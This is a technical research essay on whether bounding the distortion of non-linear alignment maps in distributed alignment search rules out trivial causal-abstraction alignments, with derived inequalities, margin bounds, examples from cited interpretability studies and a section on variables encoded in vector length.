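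Their own stopping rule on hierarchical equality could have ended training before such a drop. Training stopped after five passes over the data (1,000 steps, by our calculation) without an improvement of at least 0.001, so a plateau of 2,000 steps would have ended the search too early. We don't know whether this happened, but a low IIA under such a rule is weak evidence that no alignment exists.

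Numerical precision had a similar effect. For the two smallest language models, the search converged only after Sutter and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic and used a learning rate ten times higher than for the larger models, without changing the map's depth or width. The random seed could also decide the outcome. Among five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different seeds, one learned the task but did not align even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues lacked the computing resources to tune the map and suspect that they had not trained it well enough.

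If a size limit works because the search fails, it will stop working when someone trains the same map for longer or with a better optimiser. Neither depth nor width directly limits how steep F and G can become.

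## What does a Lipschitz or margin bound rule out?

A bound on distortion limits how steep an alignment map can be, whatever its depth or width. It rules out trivial alignments that turn tiny differences between hidden states into moves large enough to change the network's output, but not those that rely on large differences, even when the network never uses them. How much it excludes depends on the distance between the two hidden states in each swap and on the margin, which is how far a hidden state must move before the output changes.

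### Bounding one direction only

Limiting only the Lipschitz constant of φ is pointless, because dividing all its latent coordinates by 1,000 reduces a constant of 1,000 to 1 without changing the result of any swap. Limiting only the constant of the inverse is also pointless, because we can multiply the coordinates instead.

This rescaling doesn't change the distortion K, which is the product of the two constants. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) defines distortion as ν/μ for a map that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) instead uses the larger of the two Lipschitz constants. This maximum is 1 for an orthogonal map but rises to 1,000 when we divide the latents by 1,000, so it penalises a choice of units that affects no experiment.

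The inverse can also fail in practice, even when the forward Lipschitz constant is bounded. In an example in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), a stack of affine coupling blocks shrinks some directions more as it gets deeper. The inverse has to stretch them back, and rounding errors eventually make the network impossible to invert numerically.

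### How far can a swap move a state?

We derived the inequality in this section ourselves. Let φ have Lipschitz constant L and let φ⁻¹ have Lipschitz constant M, so that K = LM. Let d be the distance between the base state h_b and the source state h_s.

1. The two latent vectors are at most L·d apart.
2. The mixed latent differs from the base's latent only in the swapped block, so it is also at most L·d away from it.
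3. Decoding stretches this distance by at most M.

Therefore

|h′ − h_b| ≤ K·|h_s − h_b|

If the algorithm requires an output different from the network's output on the base, h′ must lie at least the base's margin m_b away from h_b, so K must be at least m_b/d. In the theorem for unrestricted maps, the stand-ins could lie anywhere in the space, but under a map with distortion K they must lie within K·d of the base.

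The same argument applies to the source, because the mixed latent differs from the source's latent only in the blocks that we did not swap. These two differences are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a stronger result:

|h′ − h_b|² + |h′ − h_s|² ≤ K²·d²

When the algorithm requires an output that neither state gives, K must therefore be at least √(m_b² + m_s²)/d. For orthogonal maps, K is 1 and the two sides are equal, so h′ lies on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from base to source.

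The two-neuron network for "p and q" has a correct alignment that satisfies the bound. The network answers True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The states for (False, True) and (True, False) are 1.41 apart, and both give False, lying 0.85 and 0.37 from the boundary. Swapping p from the second input into the first should give True, which requires K to be at least 0.93/1.41, or about 0.65. The rotation that aligns this network has K = 1, which is above that minimum.

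### Most swaps escape the bound

The inequality rules out no map if the base and the source already give different outputs and the algorithm's output is one of them. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes in a proof that the straight segment between two differently labelled points must cross the decision boundary. Neither margin can then exceed d, so the required K is at most 1, and every map meets this requirement because its K is at least 1.

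In a task with two answers, the bound therefore matters only when both states give the same answer and the algorithm requires the other one. For hierarchical equality, if each pair of objects matches half the time, independently, then by our count a quarter of single-variable swaps are of this kind, both for the algorithm with two equality variables and for the one that copies x₁. The names task has more such swaps because, when the source story has different names, any swap that changes the order requires the base's other name, which neither state gives.

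A map with distortion K must therefore fail on every swap that requires a higher K, so its IIA can be at most 1 minus the share of such swaps. This limit holds for all maps with that distortion, regardless of training time, whereas the failed searches in the previous section showed only that one optimiser had found nothing. But for single-variable swaps in hierarchical equality, this argument cannot give a limit below 0.75.

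### An example from a trained network

Sutter and colleagues measured how close hidden states come to each other in their hierarchical equality network. We calculated the last two columns below using the simpler bound m_b/d. They did not measure the margin, so we used the smallest distance between states with different outputs in its place.

| Layer | Closest states with different outputs | Closest with different equality variables | Closest overall | K needed for the equality algorithm | K needed for copying x₁ |
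|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.00057 | 2.2 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.00045 | 2.7 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.015 | 0.00033 | 5.9 | 270 |

In the third layer, the closest states with different equality variables are 0.015 apart. States with different outputs are at least 0.089 apart, so these two must give the same output. That is possible only if both variables differ, as when both pairs match in one input and neither matches in the other. Swapping one variable between them must therefore change the output, which means moving the state about 0.089 when the source is 0.015 away. This requires a K of about 6.

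The closest states overall are 0.00033 apart and agree on both equality variables. If the left pair matches in the base, swapping in a different x₁ breaks the match and reverses the answer. A move of 0.089 in response to a difference of 0.00033 requires a K of about 270. If both states have a margin of 0.089, the stronger inequality raises the two figures to about 8 and 380.

Given these numbers, a limit of K = 20 would rule out a perfect alignment with the copying algorithm but not with the equality algorithm. Both figures rise from layer to layer because the network gradually merges states that share an answer, and φ has to separate them again.

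The input row shows that the stand-in for the margin can be wrong. The identity map puts x₁ in its own block at the input with K = 1, but the calculated minimum is 2. Either the true margin is smaller than 0.17 or the network would get this swap wrong, and both are plausible. By the correct rule, an input with x₁ = x₂ has no margin, because the slightest change to x₁ breaks the match. A trained network will miss a change that small, so the swap may fail under any map.

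The figures have other weaknesses:

- The three minima come from different pairs of states. For the pair that is 0.089 apart, the two margins add up to at most 0.089, so one of them is at most 0.045. Using that value would halve the figures to about 3 and 135. The states in the other pairs could have smaller or larger margins.
- The distances are averages over ten repetitions that varied widely. The standard deviations in the third layer are 0.043, 0.010 and 0.00028. Shifting every distance by one standard deviation in the least or most favourable direction gives a K between about 2 and 26 for the equality algorithm, and between about 75 and 2,600 for copying x₁.
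- The closest pair overall may not demand a new output. If the left pair does not match in the base, swapping in another x₁ almost never changes the answer. At the input, the closest pair probably does demand one. Inputs in which both pairs match vary in only 8 dimensions, so they lie closest together. We would expect their smallest distance to be about 0.086, and the measured average is 0.085. We can't make the same check for the third layer.
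- Minimum distances describe the rarest swaps. A map with a K of 50 might fail on the closest pairs and still have an IIA near 1, because a random base and source are usually much further apart. To calculate the limit on IIA, we would need the margin and the distance for every swap in the test.

Copying x₁ needs a K about 45 times higher than the other algorithm does. This ratio is more robust than either K alone, because the margin cancels out if the states involved have similar margins.

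A low required K still does not make the equality algorithm a correct description of the third layer. In Sutter and colleagues' definition of the network, only a linear map and a softmax follow that layer. If the code matches this definition, one direction of the third layer already encodes the answer, and no later step compares the two equalities. An alignment there would have to use φ to compute the comparison, and a limit of K = 20 might allow such an alignment.

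### Bounding the margin from below

A lower bound on K is valid only if we have not overestimated the margin. Research on certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer, supplies such a margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this field, notes that a classifier's answer cannot be Lipschitz because it jumps at the decision boundary. The logits can be Lipschitz. They are the scores that the later layers give each output, and the classifier picks the output with the highest score.

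Suppose output c wins at a hidden state. For each rival output j, let gap_j be the difference between the logits of c and j, and let Λ_j be the Lipschitz constant of that difference. The gap must fall to zero before j can win, and it falls by at most Λ_j per unit of distance. So

margin ≥ the smallest gap_j/Λ_j over all rivals j

For example, if the only rival has a gap of 4 and a Λ of 20, the margin is at least 4/20 = 0.2. If a swap from a source 0.05 away must change the output, then K must be at least 0.2/0.05 = 4.

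*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) gives a short proof for networks whose last layer is linear and whose earlier part has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Λ_j is then at most the length of the difference between the two outputs' weight vectors. If only a linear map follows the layer we examine, this length is exactly Λ_j, and for two outputs the margin is exactly the gap divided by it. We could then replace the stand-in of 0.089 with true margins with almost no extra computation. For deeper networks, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) derives these constants from the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

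A cruder method uses one Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of logits. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the margin is then at least 0.71 times the gap between the top two logits, divided by L. No stronger guarantee follows from L alone.

Other estimates take less computation but guarantee nothing. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) divides the logit gap by the length of its gradient at the hidden state, which assumes that the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate away from that state. The logit gap alone is even less informative. According to *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), training a network for larger logit gaps does not necessarily increase its margins, because its logits may change rapidly near the decision boundary.

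The bound is harder to use for language models because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor problem, because the real inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded. A swapped hidden state need not come from a real input, but the distortion inequality keeps it within K·d of the base, so we need a Lipschitz constant only on the ball of that radius around the base.

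The constants can still be large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for tokens of bounded size, the local Lipschitz constant of one attention layer grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly with the fourth root, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. On text chosen to be difficult, it grew with the square root. A guarantee for a deep model multiplies such constants over many layers, so the certified margin may be far below the true one. The K required by that margin could then fall below 1, which would exclude nothing.

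### What survives the bound

We can see the bound's effect by varying the scale, D, of the information that a network ignores. In the earlier four-input network, h₁ is 1 if the two bits match and −1 if they don't. We number the inputs from 1 to 4 and set both h₂ and h₃ to D times the input's number. The later layers use only h₁ to decide the answer. As before, the wrong algorithm copies p into V, then compares it with q.

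Inputs 2 and 3 both give False, and swapping V between them must give True. Their hidden states are √2·D apart and both margins are 1, so the stronger inequality requires K to be at least 1/D.

We can get an upper limit by building a trivial alignment explicitly. V's block is h₂, and the other block holds h₃ and h₁ − g(h₂, h₃). The function g is 0 on the four observed states. At each mixture for which the algorithm requires the opposite of the base's output, g is 2 or −2, whichever reverses the sign of h₁. The mixtures lie at least D apart, so g can consist of separate cones of height 2 and radius D/2, which have a slope of 4/D. We can smooth the cones, which makes them slightly steeper.

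| Scale D of the ignored neurons | K that the inequality requires | K of this map as written | K after rescaling coordinates within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,602 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 1 (no restriction) | 1.22 | 1.22 |

With D = 0.001, a limit of K = 100 excludes every perfect alignment with the wrong algorithm, including those we have not thought of. But even a limit of K = 2 would allow a trivial alignment when D = 20, because one exists that is almost a rigid motion.

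Trivial alignments thus remain possible under such a bound when the observed states are few and far apart compared with their margins. Suppose any two states differ by at least δ in each block, and no mixture has to move more than a distance A to reach the output it needs. We can then add a cone of height A and radius δ/2 at each mixture. This gives an invertible residual layer with slope 2A/δ, whose K is at most 1.5 when δ is ten times A. Adding inputs makes this harder because it brings the states closer together, but the smallest distance shrinks slowly. For states that vary in eight dimensions, halving it takes 16 times as many inputs.

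Wide random networks may meet this condition. If each neuron's typical value stays the same as a layer gets wider, distances between hidden states grow with the square root of the width. With the usual scaling of the next layer's weights, the logits, their Lipschitz constants and the margins stay roughly the same. By this rough calculation, a layer 100 times wider requires a K 10 times lower. This fits Geiger and colleagues' earlier finding that orthogonal maps, which have K = 1, began to align random networks once the hidden layer was very wide.

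A trivial alignment can have low distortion without being a lookup table. *Parasite Features* describes a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by grammatical number. The paper adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones and has no outgoing weights. V's block in an alignment map can be the direction at 45 degrees to both this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

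As an example with our own numbers, suppose the model outputs "are" when its coordinate along the verb direction is positive, and the coordinate is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". Swapping V's block from the second sentence into the first moves the coordinate by half the difference in the gender neuron, from −0.5 to 0.5. The model now outputs "are", as if gender determined the verb. The map is a rotation, so K is 1. If the inert neuron's values were only −0.01 and 0.01, the same change would require a K of at least 35.

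In experiments, DAS found such features in syntactic agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. *Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model, even with rotations. A distortion bound can't rule out these features if the unused information is strong enough.

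### Which K belongs to an alignment

The last two columns of the table describe the same alignment. With D = 0.1, the map as written has a K of 1,602. Multiplying the latent coordinates for h₂ and h₃ by about 40 reduces K to 80, and every swap still produces the same hidden state. A researcher who computed K from the first version would overstate the distortion twentyfold and could wrongly conclude that a limit of 100 excludes this alignment.

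The inequality uses only the distance between two states and the distance that a swap moves one of them, so it holds for every version. It gives a lower bound on the smallest K among all versions, which is the K to compare with a limit. The K of any particular version is only an upper bound on that smallest K.

A single algorithm can also have several alignments, as in Zaghw and colleagues' example of a map that mixes blocks, and each alignment has its own smallest K. A limit on K excludes the algorithm only if it is below all of these values. The inequality can prove that it is, because it assumes nothing about φ except its distortion.

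*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that rescaling a hidden layer can make its margins arbitrarily large without changing the network's classifications. To compare margins between networks, the paper divides them by the layer's total variance. We don't need this correction when the whole layer is rescaled by one factor, because the margin and the distance between states scale by that same factor.

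Rescaling single neurons does change the result. In the four-input network, the later layers ignore h₂ and h₃, so we can raise D from 0.001 to 20 without changing any output. This lowers the K required for the wrong algorithm from at least 1,000 to at most 1.22. A distortion bound therefore relies on the assumption that trained networks keep information they no longer use at a small scale compared with their margins. The network of Sutter and colleagues fits this assumption. Between the input and the third layer, the smallest distance between any two states fell about 260-fold, while the smallest distance between states with different outputs only halved.

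## How can a distortion bound be enforced, measured and chosen?

Researchers can enforce a distortion bound by building φ from layers that each have a known limit on how much they can stretch or shrink distances. Measuring the distortion of a map trained without such limits is harder, and the theory of causal abstraction sets no upper limit on K. No published alignment search seems to have used a non-linear map with a Lipschitz bound. Sutter and colleagues, for example, describe their RevNets only by depth and hidden size. The methods below therefore come mostly from other work on invertible networks.

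### Building the limit into the layers

The usual way to enforce a Lipschitz bound is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and then multiplies it by a chosen constant. ReLU and similar activation functions never increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a small network is at most the product of these constants.

An invertible residual layer, y = x + f(x), keeps the Lipschitz constant of f at some c below 1, so the layer's distortion is at most (1 + c)/(1 − c). These bounds multiply when layers are stacked, so the bound for ten layers with the same c is ((1 + c)/(1 − c))¹⁰.

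A similar rule applies to the reversible layers in a RevNet. If F and G have Lipschitz constant c, we calculate that each of the layer's two steps has distortion at most s², where s = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

| Constant c of each branch | One residual layer | Ten residual layers | Ten reversible layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 59,049 | 19,900 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 6 trillion | 38 million |

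To guarantee a K of at most 20 with ten residual layers, c must be about 0.15 or less. Ten layers with branches this weak can't represent every rotation, even though a rotation has a K of 1. With c = 0.1, for example, one layer can turn the line between two points by at most 5.7 degrees, so ten layers can't produce a 90-degree rotation.

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, solve this by placing orthogonal layers between the residual ones, which adds flexibility without adding distortion. They also replace spectral normalisation, which they find very conservative, with one matrix inequality that guarantees the limits for a whole residual layer. Each residual layer has the form μx + H(x), and they choose all the matrices in H together to satisfy the inequality. A formula turns unconstrained parameters into such matrices, so ordinary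 gradient descent can train the network.

They fitted a step function with models certified to stretch distances by a factor between 0.1 and 10. Their network came much closer to those limits than spectrally normalised networks did, but it has roughly 1.5 times as many parameters and inverting it requires an iterative solver. The extra computation matters for DAS, which has to invert φ for every swap.

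### When the inverse explodes

Without such limits, training can produce a map that is invertible in exact arithmetic but not in floating point. If rounding changes a latent vector by δ, decoding can enlarge the error to as much as δ times the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues) proves that additive coupling layers have finite distortion on the whole space if their inner networks are Lipschitz, but that affine coupling layers do not unless their scaling is constant.

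Both kinds were trained as image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The table gives the condition number of the Jacobian, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest.

| Coupling | Steepness penalty | Test accuracy | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | no | 89.73% | 72,000 |
| Additive | yes | 89.71% | 300 |
| Affine | no | 89.07% | 860 trillion |
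| Affine | yes | 89.47% | 160 |

The affine network without the penalty could not recover its inputs at all. The penalty compares the network's outputs at x and at a point a tiny step away from x in a random direction, does the same for the inverse, and adds both rates of change to the training loss. It made training 1.26 times slower and had almost no effect on accuracy, so the classifiers did not need to be as steep as they were without it. The same could be true of alignment maps, so a high K in a map trained without a limit does not show that the alignment needs a high K.

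A map can also work on inputs like its training data and fail on others. Behrmann and colleagues tested whether Glow, an affine coupling model trained on CIFAR-10, could reconstruct images from other sources. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise and for 25 to 39% of the images in three other photograph collections, but never for CIFAR-10 images. A residual flow, built from layers with c below 1, never had an infinite error.

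An interchange intervention decodes mixed latents, which usually don't come from any real input, so it can run into the same problem. Encoding and decoding real hidden states is therefore not enough to test φ. Researchers should also re-encode each decoded state h′ and check that they recover the blocks they put in. A steep inverse may be one reason Sutter and colleagues needed 64-bit arithmetic for their two smallest language models.

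### Measuring the distortion of a trained map

The Jacobian of φ gives a lower bound on K. At any point, its largest singular value is the most that φ stretches tiny distances there, and 1 divided by its smallest singular value is the most that φ⁻¹ stretches them at the corresponding point. To get the bound, we take the largest value of each over many points and multiply the two. These two values may come from different points, so the condition number at one point can greatly underestimate K. For example, a map that enlarges one region tenfold and shrinks another tenfold, equally in all directions, can have a condition number of 1 in both regions, but its K is at least 100.

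Testing random directions also underestimates the maximum stretch. Suppose that φ stretches one direction of a 1,024-neuron layer by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. A random direction would typically be stretched by a factor of only 20 to 30. Power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector, reliably finds the most stretched direction.

The choice of points matters even more. The trivial alignment built from cones in the previous section is steep only around the mixtures. At the four observed states, its Jacobian only reorders the coordinates, so a researcher who checked only those states would estimate a K of 1. With D = 0.1, the true K is about 1,600, and comparing the distances between all sixteen observed and swapped states before and after applying φ gives a lower bound of 280.

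Both figures depend on the coordinates chosen within blocks, which affect no experiment. The distortion inequality avoids this. For each swap that we test, we can compute

√(|h′ − h_b|² + |h′ − h_s|²) / |h_s − h_b|

No version of the alignment can have a K below the largest of these ratios. In the cone example, the largest ratio is 20 and a K of 80 is enough after rescaling, so the smallest possible K is between 20 and 80. This method doesn't need a Jacobian.

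An upper bound has to cover the whole space. The product of layer norms provides one, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer stretches the plane tenfold horizontally and shrinks it tenfold vertically, and the next does the reverse. Their composition is the identity, which has a K of 1, but the product of the two layers' distortions is 10,000.

Margins raise the opposite difficulty, because a search gives an upper bound. We can start with a state whose output differs from that of the original state, repeatedly halve the segment between the two to find the boundary, and then move along the boundary for as long as the distance to the original state falls. Another boundary point may be closer, so a proof that a limit excludes an algorithm still needs a certified lower bound on the margin.

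### What margin bounds say about new interventions

Memorisation should be harder with a map that can't be steep, so we might hope that a limit on K guarantees a high IIA on new interventions. Statistical learning theory has results of this kind. To apply them, we treat DAS as a classification problem, where each example is a pair of base and source and the correct label is the output that the algorithm predicts. The classifier is the whole intervention, including the later layers, and its error rate is 1 minus the IIA.

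Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with high probability, and leaving out logarithms and a smaller term,

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples with a score gap below γ + B·R/(γ√n)

The score gap, or margin, is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the other answers. B is the typical length of an input, n is the number of training examples, and γ can be any positive number. R, the spectral complexity, is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction for the number and shape of the matrices.

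We can estimate the last term for an alignment map. If K is 20 and a typical hidden state is ten times as long as the distance over which the later layers can close a score gap of γ, then with 1,280,000 training interventions the term is about 20 × 10/1,131, or 0.18, before the correction. A ten-layer RevNet uses about 80 weight matrices to encode and decode if F and G have one hidden layer each, so the correction in the simplest form of the theorem is at least 80^1.5, or about 716. This raises the term to at least about 127, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the corrected term to 0.1 would take about 2 trillion interventions. The theorem covers plain stacks of layers and would need adapting to a RevNet, but that is unlikely to shrink the bound enough to make it useful.

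A test set gives a much tighter bound. With 10,000 new interventions, a standard inequality places the true IIA within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, whatever K is. Both methods assume that the new interventions come from the same distribution as the old ones, so neither would have revealed that the map for the random language model would fail on new names.

Bartlett and colleagues mainly use their bound to make comparisons. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and with random ones. The score gaps looked similar, but when divided by the spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that this division is essential, since larger weights can raise every score gap without correcting any errors. A steep φ⁻¹ could have the same effect by moving h′ far past the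 decision boundary.

Researchers could compare two algorithms by dividing the score gaps after each swap by the complexity of φ. A smaller result would suggest that the algorithm needed a more complex map to produce the same gaps, but it would not prove the algorithm wrong. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 categories, was as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though CIFAR-100's labels are real.

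By our own derivation, a limit on K can guarantee that the output stays the same near a tested pair, which a test set can't. If a new base and source lie at distances ε_b and ε_s from the tested pair, the new h′ is at most K·√(ε_b² + ε_s²) from the old one. The output stays the same as long as this is less than the margin of the old h′. With K = 20 and a margin of 0.1, √(ε_b² + ε_s²) must be less than 0.005, so the guarantee covers only close neighbours of the tested pair.

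### Limiting where a swap lands

A distortion bound limits how far a swap can move a hidden state. We could instead require the swapped state to lie on the surface that real activations occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fitting such surfaces would help rule out the degenerate solutions of Sutter and colleagues.

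They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days lie in order around a loop. To steer the model from one day to another, they moved along this curve in 50 steps, replacing the model's activation with each point in turn. For comparison, they moved along the straight line between the same two points.

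Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's outputs without intervention. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, they strayed 2.8 times as far on average with straight-line steering as with steering along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the test by searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

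*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) builds on this method but uses an autoencoder to learn the surface without labels. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which came slightly before both papers, found on synthetic surfaces that non-linear steering beats linear steering when curvature is high.

These results support curved steering, but they don't show that the surface excludes wrong algorithms. Wurgaft and colleagues always use the model's answer as the variable in their experiments. They leave intermediate variables to future work, and wrong algorithms usually differ from right ones in those variables.

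The surface would exclude many lookup tables. In the first four-input example, h₂ was at most 4 for real states but reached 43 for the stand-ins. But the surface would not exclude the trivial alignment for the network with hidden state (pq, p, q), because every swapped state there is exactly the state of a real input. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, that map's K is only 3.7, so a distortion bound would probably allow it too.

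*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses a softer version of the same idea. It adds a term to the Boundless DAS loss that pulls each h′ towards natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. The hypothesised algorithm determines those values, and any network that solves the task will answer correctly on real inputs, whichever algorithm it runs. For the (pq, p, q) network, the trivial alignment would satisfy the extra term perfectly.

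### Choosing K and a way to measure distance

No published result establishes which value of K to use. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a metric for judging whether an abstraction is valid, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could be gerrymandered to pass. It lists three partial safeguards: separate blocks, interventions on several variables at once, and a penalty for maps that ignore causal influences. A limit on K could be a fourth, but any particular number depends on how we measure distance.

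Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found neurons with outlying activations. One such neuron can make the bound useless. Suppose the margin is 2 and the base and source differ by 1 in all the other neurons together. The inequality requires a K of at least 2. If an outlier neuron also differs by 100, the required K falls below 1 and the inequality excludes nothing, even if the later layers ignore that neuron.

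Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation, the obvious remedy, can allow the trivial alignments that the distortion bound should exclude, because it enlarges neurons that hardly vary. In the example with cones and D = 0.001, the wrong algorithm needed a K of at least 1,000. After standardising, the ignored neurons vary as much as the one that decides the answer, and the inequality's lower bound on K falls to 1.1.

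Straight-line distance can also penalise a genuine representation. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a model to predict video frames of a car in a valley and found that its activations lie on a curve that folds back on itself. Activations for distant positions of the car can therefore be very close together. A φ that gives position its own coordinate has to pull them apart, which takes a large K even though the model represents position. Measuring distance along the curve instead would avoid this.

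Wurgaft and colleagues also define a distance based on the network's behaviour, which could help with neurons the network ignores. The squared length of a small step is the squared change it causes in the output distribution, plus a small number ε times its ordinary squared length. In the example of "is" and "are", the inert gender neuron has values of −1 and 1, which count as −0.01 and 0.01 if ε is 0.0001. By the earlier calculation, the spurious alignment then needs a K of at least 35, provided that a unit step along the verb direction still counts as one unit.

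This use of the distance is our own suggestion, and we know of no test of it. An obvious weakness is that a variable the network uses would seem to have almost no length at some inputs. For example, in a network that computes "p and q", changing p has no effect on the output when q is False. Averaging the distance over many inputs might help.

Whichever distance is used, plotting IIA against K for the proposed algorithm, a rival and a random network is more informative than reporting IIA at a single K. Linear maps are a good place to start. Any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling along perpendicular axes and another rotation or reflection. K is the ratio of the largest rescaling to the smallest. *Parasite Features* reports that rotations miss meaningful representations in some tasks, while more flexible linear maps find more spurious pathways. Repeating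 the search with K limited to 1, 2, 5 and so on would show where each effect begins.

To calibrate K for non-linear maps, researchers need networks whose algorithm they know. The distributive-law networks of Sutter and colleagues are not enough, because training fixed φ to the identity, which has a K of 1, so calibrating on them would always favour the strictest limit. A better test would be to train networks with φ fixed to a known non-linear map, then check how far K must rise before a search recovers the right algorithm, and whether a wrong one aligns at a lower K.

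## Can a restricted map isolate a variable carried by vector length?

In most layers, a smooth, invertible map can isolate a variable carried by vector length. It fails when the variable is the length of the whole hidden state and the states point in every direction. Linear maps fail under much weaker conditions.

In a magnitude code, the relevant part of the hidden state is x = r·u, where r is its length and u is the unit vector in its direction. The algorithm's variable V depends only on r, and u carries other information. A correct swap of V should give r_source·u_base, which has the source's length and the base's direction.

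### Why a linear block fails

If φ is linear, swapping a block adds P(h_s − h_b) to the base, where P is a fixed matrix. Suppose real inputs produce both x and −x as hidden states. They have the same length, so swapping V between them must change nothing, which means Px must be zero. If such pairs span the space, P is zero and V's block is empty.

When states lie along only a few directions, a linear block can sometimes read the length but can't write it. If every state lies on the positive half of one of two perpendicular axes, the sum of the two coordinates equals the length. But using an orthogonal map to swap that sum from (0, 2) into (1, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 0). No linear map makes such swaps give the correct state on both axes.

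We can also calculate an orthogonal map's error rate. Suppose states in the plane have length 1 or 2, their directions are spread evenly, and the later layers classify a state as long if its length exceeds some threshold. V's block is one coordinate, and α and β are the angles of the source and base from that axis. Swapping from a long source into a short base gives a squared length of 4cos²α + sin²β, and the reverse swap gives cos²α + 4sin²β. The two have the same distribution, but the first should be above the threshold and the second below it. The two success rates therefore add up to 1, so the map gets exactly half of these swaps right, wherever the threshold lies.

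### Do trained networks store variables in length?

The clearest case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to repeat a sequence. Networks of the two smallest sizes stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude. Linear interventions changed the output correctly at most 1% of the time, while interventions that used these magnitudes succeeded 83 to 87% of the time. The code also nests several items inside one another, which is a separate difficulty.

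The length of an image model's embeddings can carry information even when the training objective depends only on their direction. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied models trained on cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the embedding and so makes it longer, and embeddings of common kinds of image grow the most. In models trained on CIFAR-10, images from CIFAR-100 had clearly shorter embeddings than CIFAR-10 test images did. Length therefore indicates how familiar an image is. But swapping lengths can't change any cosine similarity, so an interchange intervention on length would have no effect on the quantity the model was trained to produce.

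Vector length may also encode a word's position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that transformers without positional embeddings encode position in the shrinking variance of their self-attention outputs, even with random weights. If attention averages t independent vectors of similar size, we would expect the length of the result to fall as 1/√t, making it a tenth as long at position 100 as at position 1. The explanation is disputed, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) instead attributes the position information to the similarity of nearby embeddings.

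In ordinary language models, the evidence mostly suggests that variables are carried by a vector's direction rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes given only the length of the hidden state performed near chance, while probes given only its direction did about as well as those given the full state. Length still affected the models' behaviour. Under strong steering, modest increases in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to a factor of 1.8 while hardly changing the steered concept.

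*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared the two more directly by moving the hidden states of Pythia-410M a fixed distance, changing only the length or only the direction. For a move of 1, changing the direction increased the prediction loss 43 times as much as changing the length did. Subject–verb agreement was more sensitive to length, since a move of 5 lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points from 89.5% when it changed the length and by 1.6 points when it changed the direction.

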